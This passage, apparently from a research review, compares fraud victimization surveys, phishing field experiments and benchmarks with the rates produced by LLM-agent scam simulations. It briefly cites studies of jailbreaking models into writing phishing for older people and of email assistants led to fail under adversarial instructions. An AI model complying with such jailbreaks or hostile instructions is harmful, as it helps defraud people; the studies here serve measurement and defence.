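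Of two Australian surveys taken at nearly the same time, the one with the narrower definition of scam victimization found a rate about four times as high. The Australian Bureau of Statistics found that 2.7% of people had experienced a scam, although it counted anyone who clicked a link or asked for further information. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026) found 11.4%, although for most scams it counted only people who had paid or handed over sensitive information. (This is a different Morgan, at the Australian Institute of Criminology.)

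Voce and Morgan's questionnaire listed nearly 30 kinds of scam, which may have helped people remember. Their 10,593 respondents came from online panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys for rewards. The researchers filled quotas by age, gender and location, and weighted the answers for education and for internet and social media use, but panel members may still encounter more scams than other people. The Australian Bureau of Statistics interviews by telephone and sometimes lets one member of a household answer for another, who may not have told them about a scam. It is therefore not obvious that either survey should be used to correct the other.

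### Mistaken answers

Because fraud is rare in any one year, a few people who wrongly say yes can greatly inflate a survey's estimate. Suppose that 1.25% of adults are victims and that 1% of everyone else mistakenly claims to be. The survey's estimate will then be about 2.2%. To cancel that error, nearly four-fifths of the real victims would have to answer no. When RTI and BJS tested early versions of their questions, people wrongly said yes because a legitimate investment had lost money, or because their fast food did not look like the picture. The researchers reworded the questions until these answers became less common.

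Surveys can also miss victims, and these errors are harder to detect. A person who gives $30 to a bogus charity may never find out that it was fake. Others know they lost money but do not consider it fraud, so the BJS screening questions avoided the word. When interviewers used it later, about 23% of the people BJS had counted as victims did not say they had been victims of fraud. Embarrassment could also keep people from telling an interviewer what happened. Voce and Morgan found shame among the reasons victims gave for not reporting cybercrime to the authorities, but a survey cannot identify people who hide a fraud from the interviewer as well.

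People also misremember dates and report events from outside the reference period, an error called telescoping. BJS adjusts for this in its main crime survey, which interviews the same households repeatedly and can rule out incidents they have already mentioned, but it did not adjust for it in the fraud questions. If people typically included frauds from the last 15 months instead of the last 12, the measured rate of 1.25% would be about 25% too high, and the true rate would be 1.0%.

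Totals of money lost are less reliable than counts of victims. Victims in the BJS survey lost $1,090 on average, but the median loss was only $200, so a minority of large losses accounts for much of the $3.2 billion total. Each respondent represents about 4,800 people, so one person who reports losing $100,000, accurately or by adding an extra zero, would add about $480 million, or 15% of the national total, but would raise the share of victims by only 0.002 percentage points. BJS caps very large amounts to protect respondents' identities, which limits the influence of any one answer but makes the total too low. A simulation's estimate of how many people are defrauded can therefore be checked against a more reliable figure than its estimate of how much they lose.

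### Why complaint counts are not a substitute

Complaint systems avoid sampling error, but most victims never use them. In the BJS survey, 14% of fraud victims had told the police, 3.1% the FTC and 1.9% the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Voce and Morgan found that 13.7% of fraud and scam victims had reported to the police or to ReportCyber, the Australian government's reporting service. Victims are more likely to contact their bank. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* (2025), which covers the year before the Bureau's latest figures, 54% of scam victims had contacted a bank or financial institution about the most serious incident, and 8.4% had contacted the police.

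Victims who report fraud to the police also tend to have lost more. In the BJS survey, they had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for the rest. They made up 14% of victims but suffered 45% of the losses. A simulation tuned to police records would therefore reproduce the large frauds and miss most of the small ones.

Dividing the number of complaints by the share of victims who complain gives a poor estimate of total victims for IC3 in 2017. Langton and colleagues put the number of comparable complaints at about 231,000. Dividing by 1.9%, the share of victims who complained according to a survey, gives about 12 million victims, or 5% of US adults. That is four times the rate found in the same survey. The 1.9% is also uncertain because, judging from the sample size, it represents about a dozen respondents.

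The same problem arises with Consumer Sentinel, an FTC database of complaints collected from many agencies. Extrapolating from the BJS survey, Langton and colleagues estimated that 619,000 victims had reported to the agencies that contribute to it, but the database held 1.14 million fraud reports. This gap does not show that the survey missed many victims, because BJS counts only people who lost money, and only 21% of Consumer Sentinel reports involved a financial loss. If the 21% applies to these fraud reports, about 239,000 remain, which is fewer than the survey estimate. People can also file several reports about one fraud. Complaint counts are useful for spotting new scams, but they cannot be used to determine which survey is right.

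In the year to June 2026, the public in England and Wales made 348,944 reports directly to the national service, Report Fraud, or about 8% of the number of fraud incidents the survey estimated. This reporting share is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different periods. The ONS does not treat recorded fraud as a reliable measure of the overall level because so many incidents go unreported.

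### A simulated rate beside a survey

When Ren and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to play the fraudsters, R_pop, the share of ordinary agents defrauded, was 11%. That is close to the 11.4% in Voce and Morgan's survey but nine times the BJS figure. A researcher who chose the survey after seeing the result could find an official figure to support many values between 1% and 16%. Researchers therefore have to choose the survey beforehand, based on what each one counts.

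On that basis, the BJS survey is the best match. Its seven types of fraud are the same as those Ren and colleagues used, and both sets are based on the same Stanford classification. BJS also leaves out card fraud and counts only people who paid. But we would have to make several conversions before calling the simulated rate of 11% nine times too high.

**Time.** The annual rate depends heavily on the assumed length of a step. Take the longer run with 100 users, where R_pop rose from 13% at step 50 to 18% at step 100, and suppose that fraud continues at that pace, with about 6% of the remaining users falling victim every 50 steps. The annual rate would then be:

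| If one step lasts | Steps per year | Share defrauded in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 52 | 13% |
| A day | 365 | 40% |
| An hour | 8,760 | Nearly 100% |

The assumption about pace is doubtful too. In the run with 1,000 users, R_pop went from 7.4% at step 50 to 16.5% at step 100, so fraud sped up slightly instead of slowing down. Data could help set the length of a step. Voce and Morgan, for example, ask people how many hours they spend online. Someone would still have to find out how many posts and messages a person deals with in an hour, and a platform's own logs would be the best source for that.

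None of the surveys counts fraudsters, so they cannot supply a realistic ratio of fraudsters to users. But some ask who received a fraudulent offer, which allows a partial check. Langton and colleagues cite a 2013 web survey of about 11,700 Americans by AARP, an organization for older people. In it, 67% had received a fraudulent offer, 6.8% had responded, and about 2% had lost money. So about 3% of those who received an offer lost money, as did about 31% of those who responded.

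In the simulation, DeepSeek-R1's ring reached 75% of users, close to the survey's 67%, but it defrauded about 55% of those it reached. This is 18 times the survey's figure if a private contact corresponds to receiving an offer, and nearly twice if it corresponds to responding to one. The right ratio is probably in between, since only some contacts lead to a conversation. The comparison suggests that the simulated users are too easy to defraud once contacted, though a single survey from 2013 is not enough to establish by how much. The survey also records only whether people received any offer, and a conversion would need the number of offers per person.

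R_pop counts losses even when they are refunded, so it is closer to the loosest BJS definition than to the standard one. BJS data can be used to convert between the two. Leaving out people who got their money back lowers the rate from 1.60% to 1.25%, or by about a fifth. Refunds matter more in England and Wales, where the Office for National Statistics estimated that about 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss, and that victims got everything back in 2.1 million of those. But these figures include card fraud, which banks commonly refund, so the same share should not be applied to people who were persuaded to send money themselves.

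The simulation includes no one over 65, but this hardly affects a comparison with the BJS rate. The survey found that 1.18% of people aged 65 or older had been defrauded, and its figures imply a rate of 1.26% for those aged 18 to 64. Leaving out the older group changes the target rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The omission would matter more for estimates of how much money people lose. The Federal Trade Commission found that, among people who reported fraud to it in 2017, those aged 70 and over lost money less often than younger people, but their median loss was much higher. The BJS survey leaves out people in institutions, so it cannot give a rate for nursing homes.

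The BJS survey counts fraud that began anywhere, including on the phone or at the front door, while the simulation covers one social media platform. Comparing them requires the share of victims whose fraud began on social media, which the published BJS tables do not give. Since that share is below 100%, the real rate to compare with R_pop is lower than 1.25%, and the gap between the two is wider than a comparison with 1.25% suggests.

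Usable data therefore exist for the refund and age conversions, but these matter least. The length of a step can move the result from 13% to nearly 100%, and it is not based on any measurement. None of the simulation studies described so far compares its rate with a victimization survey, and for this one such a comparison could not yet show whether 11% is right.

Comparing fraud types would avoid having to decide how long a simulated step lasts. In the BJS survey, 65% of victims had experienced fraud involving products and services, 11% charity fraud and 9% prize or grant fraud. Ren and colleagues' main results give a single R_pop for all types, but a breakdown of their victims by type could be compared with these shares. The benchmark's posts are evenly balanced, so they would first have to be changed to reflect the mix of offers that people receive.

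## What phishing field experiments measure

Phishing field experiments give a rate per exposure, unlike most victimization surveys, because the researchers send the emails and know who got which. Their click rates are therefore the most direct check on simulated click rates. But published click rates range from 0% to 79%, so anyone using one as a target needs to know what produced it.

### How the experiments work

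Employers run most of these experiments as part of their security training. Staff usually know that they will sometimes receive imitation phishing emails, but not when. Each email has its own link, which lets the server count visits. In some experiments, the link opens a fake login page that records whether the visitor submits anything. In others, the test ends with the click, and the link opens a page explaining the exercise.

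*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked saw a randomly assigned training page or, in the control group, an error message. The order of the emails was also randomised, so differences in click rates between emails were not caused by some emails going to more gullible people.

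Email software can make the click count too low or too high. The hospital's security team set its filter to let the imitations through, but in two of the months a faulty setting quarantined nearly all the emails for one control group, and the researchers dropped those data. Microsoft's software also visited some of the links to check them, and the researchers had to remove these visits from the click count. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, warn that automatic scanners may have inflated the click rates in their study.

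Organizers of phishing field experiments usually exempt their emails from email filters, so they measure clicks per email that reaches an inbox. This is the rate per exposure that a simulation needs. The rate per email that criminals send is lower because filters stop some of those emails.

### Generic and personalized emails

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues targeted 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, with one email each. Some emails were generic. A language model or a researcher used public information to tailor the others to the recipient.

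| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per email delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a human-written template | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by LLMs | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails have a combined rate of 3.9%. Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the emails that LLMs personalized, but they divided by emails sent for that figure and by emails delivered for their other rates. The 24.2% figure comes from 99 emails by a single author, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%.

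Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization by LLMs almost triples the click rate, but a fairer comparison using their data gives a smaller effect. Only people with public information online could get a personalized email, whereas 3,731 of the 4,331 people who got a generic one had no such information. The researchers included the other 600, who did have it, to check for bias. Those 600 people clicked on about 6% of the generic emails on average, with rates from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and the subgroup. Compared with that average, personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. Subject matter may explain part of the remaining difference, since the personalized emails mostly concerned academic life and the generic ones were an account notice and a staff survey.

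More information about the recipient did not make the emails more effective. The third of recipients with the most public information clicked on 6.3% of the personalized emails, compared with over 12% in the other two thirds. This group clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else with public information, so they do not seem to have been much more careful in general. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased detailed profiles and strayed from their content, which made the emails less specific.

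All these rates are probably low because the university trains its staff regularly, had announced the exercise a week before the first emails went out, and had told staff to delete anything suspicious.

### Easy and hard emails

Rozema and Davis measured the effect of difficulty at an American financial technology company. Each of 12,511 employees received one of 19 imitation emails, chosen at random. The company's security staff had rated the emails on the Phish Scale, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed to describe how hard a phishing email is to detect. A rater counts the cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes or an odd link, and judges how well its story fits the recipient's work. The two ratings combine as follows:

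| Cues in the email | Weak fit with work | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The click rate for hard emails was about twice the rate for easy ones, and that difference matters most for estimating a harm rate. Difficulty explains only 0.7% of the variance in clicking, but that figure describes how well difficulty predicts whether a particular person will click, and most people don't click on even the hard emails.

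Training made no significant difference to the click rate, which was 9.8% among employees without training and 10.5% among those with it. But the untrained group had only 462 members, so its rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 7% to 13%, and the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points. Ho and colleagues, who had much larger groups, found that trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain and colleagues found that the half of the staff who got a training page after falling for an email clicked more often than the other half, with 3,593 clicks against 3,087.

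The choice of email affects success rates far more than any of this. At the hospital, click rates ranged from 1.8% for a password notice to 30.8% for a message about vacation policy. Even two emails on staff benefits differed widely, at 7.6% and 30.8%. Tóth and colleagues used 31 email templates at the European holding company, and success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. The seventeenfold range at the hospital is much wider than the twofold difference between easy and hard emails on the Phish Scale, so the scale's three categories capture only part of what makes a phishing email succeed.

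### Volunteers

The highest rates come from small experiments with people who had signed up for a study. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, in return for a $5 gift card or donation. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The click rate was 12% for a generic email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that humans corrected.

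These volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. They also expected email, because the sign-up form mentioned "targeted marketing emails", though not phishing or click tracking. An employee with a full inbox has less reason to read a stranger's message. Even the generic email succeeded three times as often as the emails in Braunschweig.

With about 25 people per group, each of the two 54% figures has an interval from about 35% to 72%, which is too wide to establish that AI had matched human experts. An earlier experiment with 112 volunteers, reported by Heiding and Park (2024) in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, gave a different ranking, with click rates of 19–28% for generic emails, 30–44% for emails by GPT-4, and 69–79% for emails that people had designed using a set of psychological rules. Emails written by people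 did better than AI emails there and in Braunschweig, and tied with them in the later volunteer study, where the AI emails used more personal detail. The language models in all three experiments are now old, so the order may have changed again.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written phishing emails "compromised" 11% of 108 older volunteers. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, the participants were unpaid and had consented, and five of the nine emails drew clicks. "Compromised" means only that someone clicked, since nobody took money or banking details. The interval around the 11% is wide (about 6% to 18%), and the study had no younger participants, so it cannot show that older people are easier to deceive. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to fall for an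 email.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Experiment | People | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phishing in Organizations* | 14,733 employees | Clicks per email | 5.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | Clicks per email delivered | 3.9% generic, 10.4% LLM-personalized, 24.2% human-personalized |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 employees | Clicks per email | 7.0% easy, 15.0% hard |
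| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 university staff | Clicks per email | 12.5% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital staff | Clicks per email | 1.8% to 30.8% |
| Ho and colleagues | The same staff | People who clicked at least once in eight months | 56% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | People who clicked | 11% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | People who clicked | 12% generic, 54–56% other emails |
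| Heiding and Park | 112 volunteers | Clicks | 19–28% generic, 69–79% human-designed |

The hospital's cumulative rate was 9.7% after the first round and reached 56%, similar to the volunteers' rates, only after eight rounds.

The denominator can change a rate just as much. The staff whom Hydari and colleagues studied clicked on 12.5% of all emails but on about 35% of those they opened, though the second figure is approximate because the software tracked openings only in some rounds. Counting inactive accounts also lowers the rate. The hospital's figures leave out people who did not log in during the study. Czybik and colleagues collected addresses from the web and guessed others from common names, and could not check beforehand which were in use. They suggest inactive accounts as one reason their generic email drew a lower rate than the 5% to 7% in the university's earlier exercises.

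*Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which covers more than 68,000 delivered emails at 36 organizations over three years, reports marked differences between industries. A rate from one hospital or bank is therefore a weak guide to employees in general. It is an even weaker guide to people reading private email at home, and none of the large experiments covers them.

### What people say they would do

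A survey that asks people how they would react to an email costs less than a field experiment and deceives nobody. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. Participants knew that the emails were imitations. For each one, they chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete or report, and they chose to open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 cases. The share was 31.9% when GPT-4o received only the person's workplace, and 43.0% when it also received their name, job and duties, a colleague's name and a shared project.

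The corresponding observed click rates in Braunschweig were 3.9% for generic emails and 10.4% for LLM-personalized ones. Stated intentions were about eight times as high at the lower end and four times as high at the upper end. These ratios are rough because the people and the emails differed, and Francia and colleagues say their figures do not estimate behaviour in an inbox. Personalization helped the attacker in both studies, but the rates and the size of the effect differed.

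Attention may account for much of the gap. Survey participants have to look at every email, while university staff opened only about 35%. If people opened 35% of emails and clicked on 36.9% of those, they would click on about 13% of all emails, close to the 12.5% that Hydari and colleagues observed. The close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that a rate based on people's stated intentions can be far too high even when those intentions are not wildly wrong.

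An LLM agent given one email and a list of actions is in much the same position as the survey participant. Its answer is more like a stated intention than a click, even if the researcher records it as a click.

### Pitfalls in repeated tests

Many organizations repeat phishing exercises for years, which produces large logs that are easy to misread. In most programmes, only people who click see the training page. Comparing trained and untrained employees therefore means comparing clickers with non-clickers, which makes the training look harmful even if it does nothing.

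A common remedy is to compare each person only with themselves, but this gives misleading results when there are few rounds. Suppose someone receives ten emails, one per round, and clicks only on the fifth, purely by chance. She does not click in the round after her click, so her click rate there is 0%. Eight of the rounds without a click are followed by another round, and she clicks after one of them (the fourth), a rate of 12.5%. The click seems to have made her more careful, although we assumed it had no effect.

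Hydari and colleagues show how much the estimated effect of a past click depends on the method. When they compared people only with themselves, a click seemed to lower the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 percentage points. Without correction for differences between people, a click seemed to raise that chance by 11.6 points. Both estimates are well outside the range of 1.4 to 7.1 points that their preferred methods gave.

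They also found that the effect of a previous click depended on how many persuasion cues, such as urgency or authority, the two emails shared. In the model with an average effect of 7.1 points, a previous click raised the chance of another by 4.1 points if the emails shared no cues and by 11.1 points if they shared all of them. A simulation that treats each agent's clicks as independent would miss this, even if each agent had the right average susceptibility.

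Trends over time are equally hard to interpret. Tóth and colleagues report that mandatory training halved the phishing success rate within six months. But everyone who fell for an email had to take the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the mix of emails changed during the study. Success rates range from 0% to 36% across templates, so a switch to less effective emails could produce the same decline.

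### What a click leaves out

The share of clicks that lead to a further dangerous step varies. It was 73% in *Phishing in Organizations*. At the university in Hydari and colleagues' study, employees submitted credentials for 3.0% of emails in the rounds that asked for them, about a quarter of the overall click rate. Most of the other experiments record nothing after the click. Some clicks may not be mistakes. Czybik and colleagues asked staff not to click on suspicious links even if they thought the email was part of the exercise, presumably because some people do so out of curiosity.

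Colleagues can also interrupt a real attack by reporting the email. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the training group, the first report came before the first click. A security team could then delete the email from the remaining inboxes. In an exercise the emails stay where they are, so the click rate may overstate how many people would click in a real attack. None of the experiments measures whether a stolen password leads to a compromised account or a payment.

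### What a simulation would have to reproduce

To reproduce the rate measured in an experiment, a simulation needs the same emails, a similar population and the same denominator. Tóth and colleagues have published their templates and success rates, so a researcher could show LLM agents the emails that real employees received. The comparison would be imprecise for some templates, which went to only one or two groups of about 43 people. No clicks among 43 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. The templates have also been public since 2025, so they may be in the training data of newer models.

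The simulated rate should also rise with difficulty, roughly doubling from easy to hard emails if the fintech company is typical. An agent could fail here by recognizing both kinds as phishing. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious 381 emails were, nearly all of them phishing, it classified 97% correctly and raised no false alarms. To play an employee, a model with that ability has to detect phishing less well than it can, and by the right amount for each email.

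Ranking types of email is an easier test for a simulation. Generic versus personalized emails is a good first comparison, because personalized ones did better in both experiments that compared the two. Human versus AI authors is a poor test because the experiments disagree on which does better.

The spread between people is harder to match than any average. The hospital's employees received about 7.5 emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them. The table compares how often they clicked with what would happen if everyone had the same 12.7% chance each time:

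| Number of clicks in eight months | Actual share of employees | Share if all were equally susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 36% |
| One | 30% | 39% |
| Two | 16% | 19% |
| Three | 6% | 5% |
| Four or more | 3.5% | 1% |

More employees than expected never clicked, and over three times as many as expected clicked at least four times. These frequent clickers made up 3.5% of employees and produced about 15% of all clicks. Staff who joined or left during the study received fewer emails, which may explain some of the employees who never clicked but cannot explain the excess of frequent clickers.

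## Do simulated people respond to threats as real people do?

No published study seems to have compared how people and LLM agents respond to the same phishing messages or payment scams. Researchers have made such comparisons for related decisions: whether to give away personal information, whether to believe and share a false claim, and whether to change one's mind after hearing an argument. The agents often differ greatly from people in these tests, and are more cautious than people in some and more gullible in others.

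### Scam simulations that lack a human comparison

In an early and optimistic paper, *Harnessing large language models to simulate realistic human responses to social engineering*, Asfour and Murillo (2023) concluded that language models can realistically simulate how people respond to phishing, and that some personality traits make a person more susceptible. But a realistic response may still be rare, and a harm rate depends on how often people respond that way.

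*From Trust to Compromise*, by Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, defines harm more strictly than earlier simulators, which checked only for requests for personal information within the chat. Its simulator, PhishSim, checks whether the simulated victim completes an action outside the chat. That event is closer to a real loss, but a language model still determines whether the victim complies.

*Bot Wars Evolved* (2025) compares its simulated phone scams with 338 transcripts of scam-baiting videos on YouTube, 179 hours in total. These transcripts can show whether a simulated call resembles a real one, but not how often victims pay, because scam-baiters only pretend to fall for the scam.

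*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email assistants, which are LLM agents that handle a person's mail, can fail more than 97% of the time under instructions chosen to make them fail. It cites human phishing rates of about 9% to 20%. The gap doesn't measure how realistic simulated people are, because the assistants were not playing people, but it does show how much instructions alone can change a model's failure rate. *AgentPhishing* (2026) reports that assistants that handled existing phishing emails well could still comply with newly generated ones. If simulated people behave the same way, their click rate on well-known emails is a poor guide to their click rate on new ones.

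A direct test would also need a prompt that does not coach the agent. Miao and colleagues' prompt urged the simulated recipients to be careful and asked them to list any red flags they saw in the email, though employees don't usually write such a list before deciding whether to click.

### A benchmark of privacy decisions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They turned 15 published studies of people into a benchmark of 30 tests, called SP-ABCBench. For each test, they created as many agents as the original study had participants, with a similar mix of sex, age, education and income. The agents filled in the same questionnaire or chose what to do in a described situation. Each test gives a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is supposed to mean perfect agreement with the human results.

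The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64. The tests fall into three groups:

| Group | Tests | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 4 | How concerned people say they are about data collection | 65.9 |
| Coherence | 15 | Whether people who are more concerned also see more risk | 59.2 |
| Behaviour | 11 | Whether people reveal more on a casual website than on a formal one | 56.1 |

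The scores mean something different in each group, and they are not percentages of correct answers. For attitudes, the score is 100 × (1 − |d|/2), where d is the gap between the simulated and human averages in standard deviations. An average score of 65.9 implies an average gap of at least 0.68 standard deviations. By convention, a gap under 0.2 is negligible.

The coherence scores split into two clusters. The median was 76, which for a correlation corresponds to an error of about 0.12, but many tests failed almost completely and pulled the average down to 59. So agent populations often reproduce known relationships fairly well, but researchers cannot rely on them to reproduce a relationship that nobody has checked.

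The behaviour tests matter most for a harm rate. Each one compares how often agents do something under two conditions, for example how often they disclose sensitive information on a casual website and on a professional one. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio r, which is above 1 if the effect runs in the same direction as in the human study. The score, before multiplying by 100, is

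s = 0.5r, if r is between 0 and 1

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × ln(r) / ln(100), if r is above 1, with r capped at 100

The human ratio appears nowhere in this formula. It gives a higher score to a larger effect in the right direction, regardless of how large the effect was in people:

| Simulated ratio r | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (wrong direction) | 40 |
| 1 (no effect) | 50 |
| 1.4 | 54 |
| 2 | 58 |
| 10 | 75 |
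| 63 | 95 |
| 100 or more | 100 |

Suppose people disclose 1.4 times as often on the casual website. Agents that match this ratio exactly score 54, while agents that exaggerate it to 10 score 75. Li and colleagues highlight scores above 95 on some behaviour tests as examples of high alignment, but by the printed formula such a score requires a ratio of at least 63. With 100 agents in each condition, that could mean 63 disclosures in one and one in the other, a difference that few experiments on people come close to.

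The appendix doesn't resolve the problem. According to its descriptions of five of the eleven behaviour tests, a value closer to the published one indicates better alignment. The score should measure that closeness, but the printed formula doesn't. The appendix also reports a check of whether the rankings of models depend on the settings in the scoring formulas, but the check varies only the settings for attitudes and coherence. The researchers' code may differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, a behaviour score above 50 supports a claim about direction but not about size.

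One test may be scored backwards. In the original experiment, people revealed more when they had explicit control over which of their answers would be published. The appendix divides disclosure under low control by disclosure under high control and counts a ratio above 1 as matching this finding, but a match would be a ratio below 1. As printed, the test gives agents that behave like the people in the experiment lower scores (under 50) than agents that do the opposite (over 50).

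The results are modest even as a test of direction. The median behaviour score was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.15. So in half of all combinations of model, persona and test, the simulated effect was either an increase of 15% or less or a change in the wrong direction.

The choice of persona can reverse a result. On the test with the two websites, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 76 when its personas contained only demographic facts, and 1 when they also described traits relevant to the test. The scoring formula implies that agents with only demographic facts disclosed about 11 times as often on the casual website as on the professional one, while agents with the added traits disclosed about 48 times as often on the professional one. The first group treated the casual quiz as harmless fun, but the second distrusted it because they did not know who was asking.

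Another test asked agents to sign up on a website, with or without a visible link to a privacy policy. When the personas described a general attitude to security and privacy, 99 or 100 of every 100 agents gave false details in both conditions. With personas written for the test, all 100 gave false details without the link, but only 21 did with it. Li and colleagues describe the second result as close to the published effect. However, the share giving real details rose from 0% to 79%, so the ratio between the two conditions has zero in the denominator. It would reach the formula's cap and earn 100 points whatever real people had done.

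Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason lowered its score slightly, from 60.0 to 59.1. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be worse at imitating hasty and imperfect decisions. That is plausible, but over a third of the tests use the behaviour formula, which would also lower a model's score for producing small, realistic effects. The other tests give clearer evidence, and in those GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest of its family, had the best attitude score of all twelve models. None of the twelve is among today's strongest models, so the pattern may have changed.

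All eleven behaviour tests concern privacy, such as paying more at a shop that protects customers' data or hiding a profile from strangers. They are closer to phishing than most social science experiments are, because they involve giving information to a party who may misuse it. But nobody in them is trying to steal from the participant, so a good score would not validate a simulated phishing click rate. Li and colleagues accept simulations for brainstorming users' concerns, but say that estimating adoption rates or effect sizes "requires accuracy that current methods do not reliably achieve".

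### Believing and sharing misinformation

A more demanding test is to compare each agent with the person it is meant to represent. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) did this in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, using three online surveys, two American and one South Korean. Participants had rated false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said whether they would share them. The researchers gave language models each participant's demographics, attitudes, media habits and information about the people they talk to, then asked the models the same questions about the claims.

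They used 13 setups (five reasoning models, and four chat models with and without written reasoning) and averaged the answers. The table gives the results for their original prompt. A rank correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rank people in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| | Health, US | Climate, US | Pandemic politics, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 | 377 | 708 |
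| Correlation of simulated with human belief | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of simulated with human sharing | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that profiles explain, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief that profiles explain, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |

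Choi and colleagues call the agreement between simulated and human answers moderate, which overstates correlations between 0.02 and 0.32. But the profiles don't contain enough information to predict beliefs much better. A regression fitted to the human data explains only 7% of the variation in health beliefs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. The language models reached 0.24 without seeing any participant's answers to those questions. For climate beliefs, the figures are 0.32 for the regression and 0.29 for the models. The comparison is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation, but it suggests that the models predicted beliefs from these profiles nearly as well as a regression could. They did worse on sharing. For the climate claims, the regression corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, and the models reached 0.15.

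More seriously, the simulated answers follow the profile too closely. Two human participants with the same profile often disagree about a claim, whereas the profile explains about three-quarters or more of the variation in agents' beliefs. Trust in science, political leaning and social media use were among the traits whose effect differed most between the simulated and human data. Such a simulation can get the average right and still exaggerate the differences between groups, so it could lead an agency to aim a campaign at people who are hardly more susceptible than everyone else.

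Part of the gap may come from averaging 13 answers for each profile, which removes much of the random variation in a single answer. Each human answer comes from one person on one day, so it keeps that variation. A simulation that runs on one model would probably produce somewhat less regular answers than the table suggests.

The agents also mostly share what they believe, which makes the link between belief and sharing too strong. Real people share some claims they doubt, because the claims are funny, alarming or useful in an argument, and keep quiet about some they believe. In the simulation, a fact check that reduces belief is likely to reduce sharing by nearly as much, but its benefit on a real network would be smaller.

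The agents also made little use of the information in their prompts about a person's social circle. In the human data, removing this information from the regression made its predictions of both belief and sharing noticeably worse. In the simulated data, removing it made little or no difference. This is a weakness in agents meant to simulate how misinformation spreads from person to person.

### Being persuaded by a chatbot

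Surveys record what people think at one moment, but scammers try to change what people think. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested persuasion for a benign purpose, making participants care more about the environment. Each participant answered a questionnaire before and after either reading a fixed text or exchanging five rounds of messages with a chatbot.

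The three groups were American adults, agents built from those adults' characteristics ("simulated participants"), and agents with invented profiles ("synthetic participants"). The abstract gives a total of 3,200, but the three groups of 1,200 it lists add up to 3,600. After exclusions, the researchers had 1,129 people, 1,129 simulated participants and 1,200 synthetic ones, or 3,458 in all.

The people barely changed, while both artificial groups changed a great deal. The figures below are average changes on scales that run from 0 to 1:

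| Outcome | People | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| Sustainable consumption | 0.017 | 0.139 | 0.246 |
| Intentions to act | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.187 |
| Self-reported behaviour (use of disposable plastic) | 0.001 | −0.209 | −0.166 |

Doudkin and colleagues call this the "synthetic persuasion paradox". Giving agents the characteristics of real participants reduced the exaggeration in the first three outcomes but did not remove it. The simulated participants' intentions were also about 0.07 higher than people's before any persuasion, a gap ten times as large as the change the chatbots produced in people.

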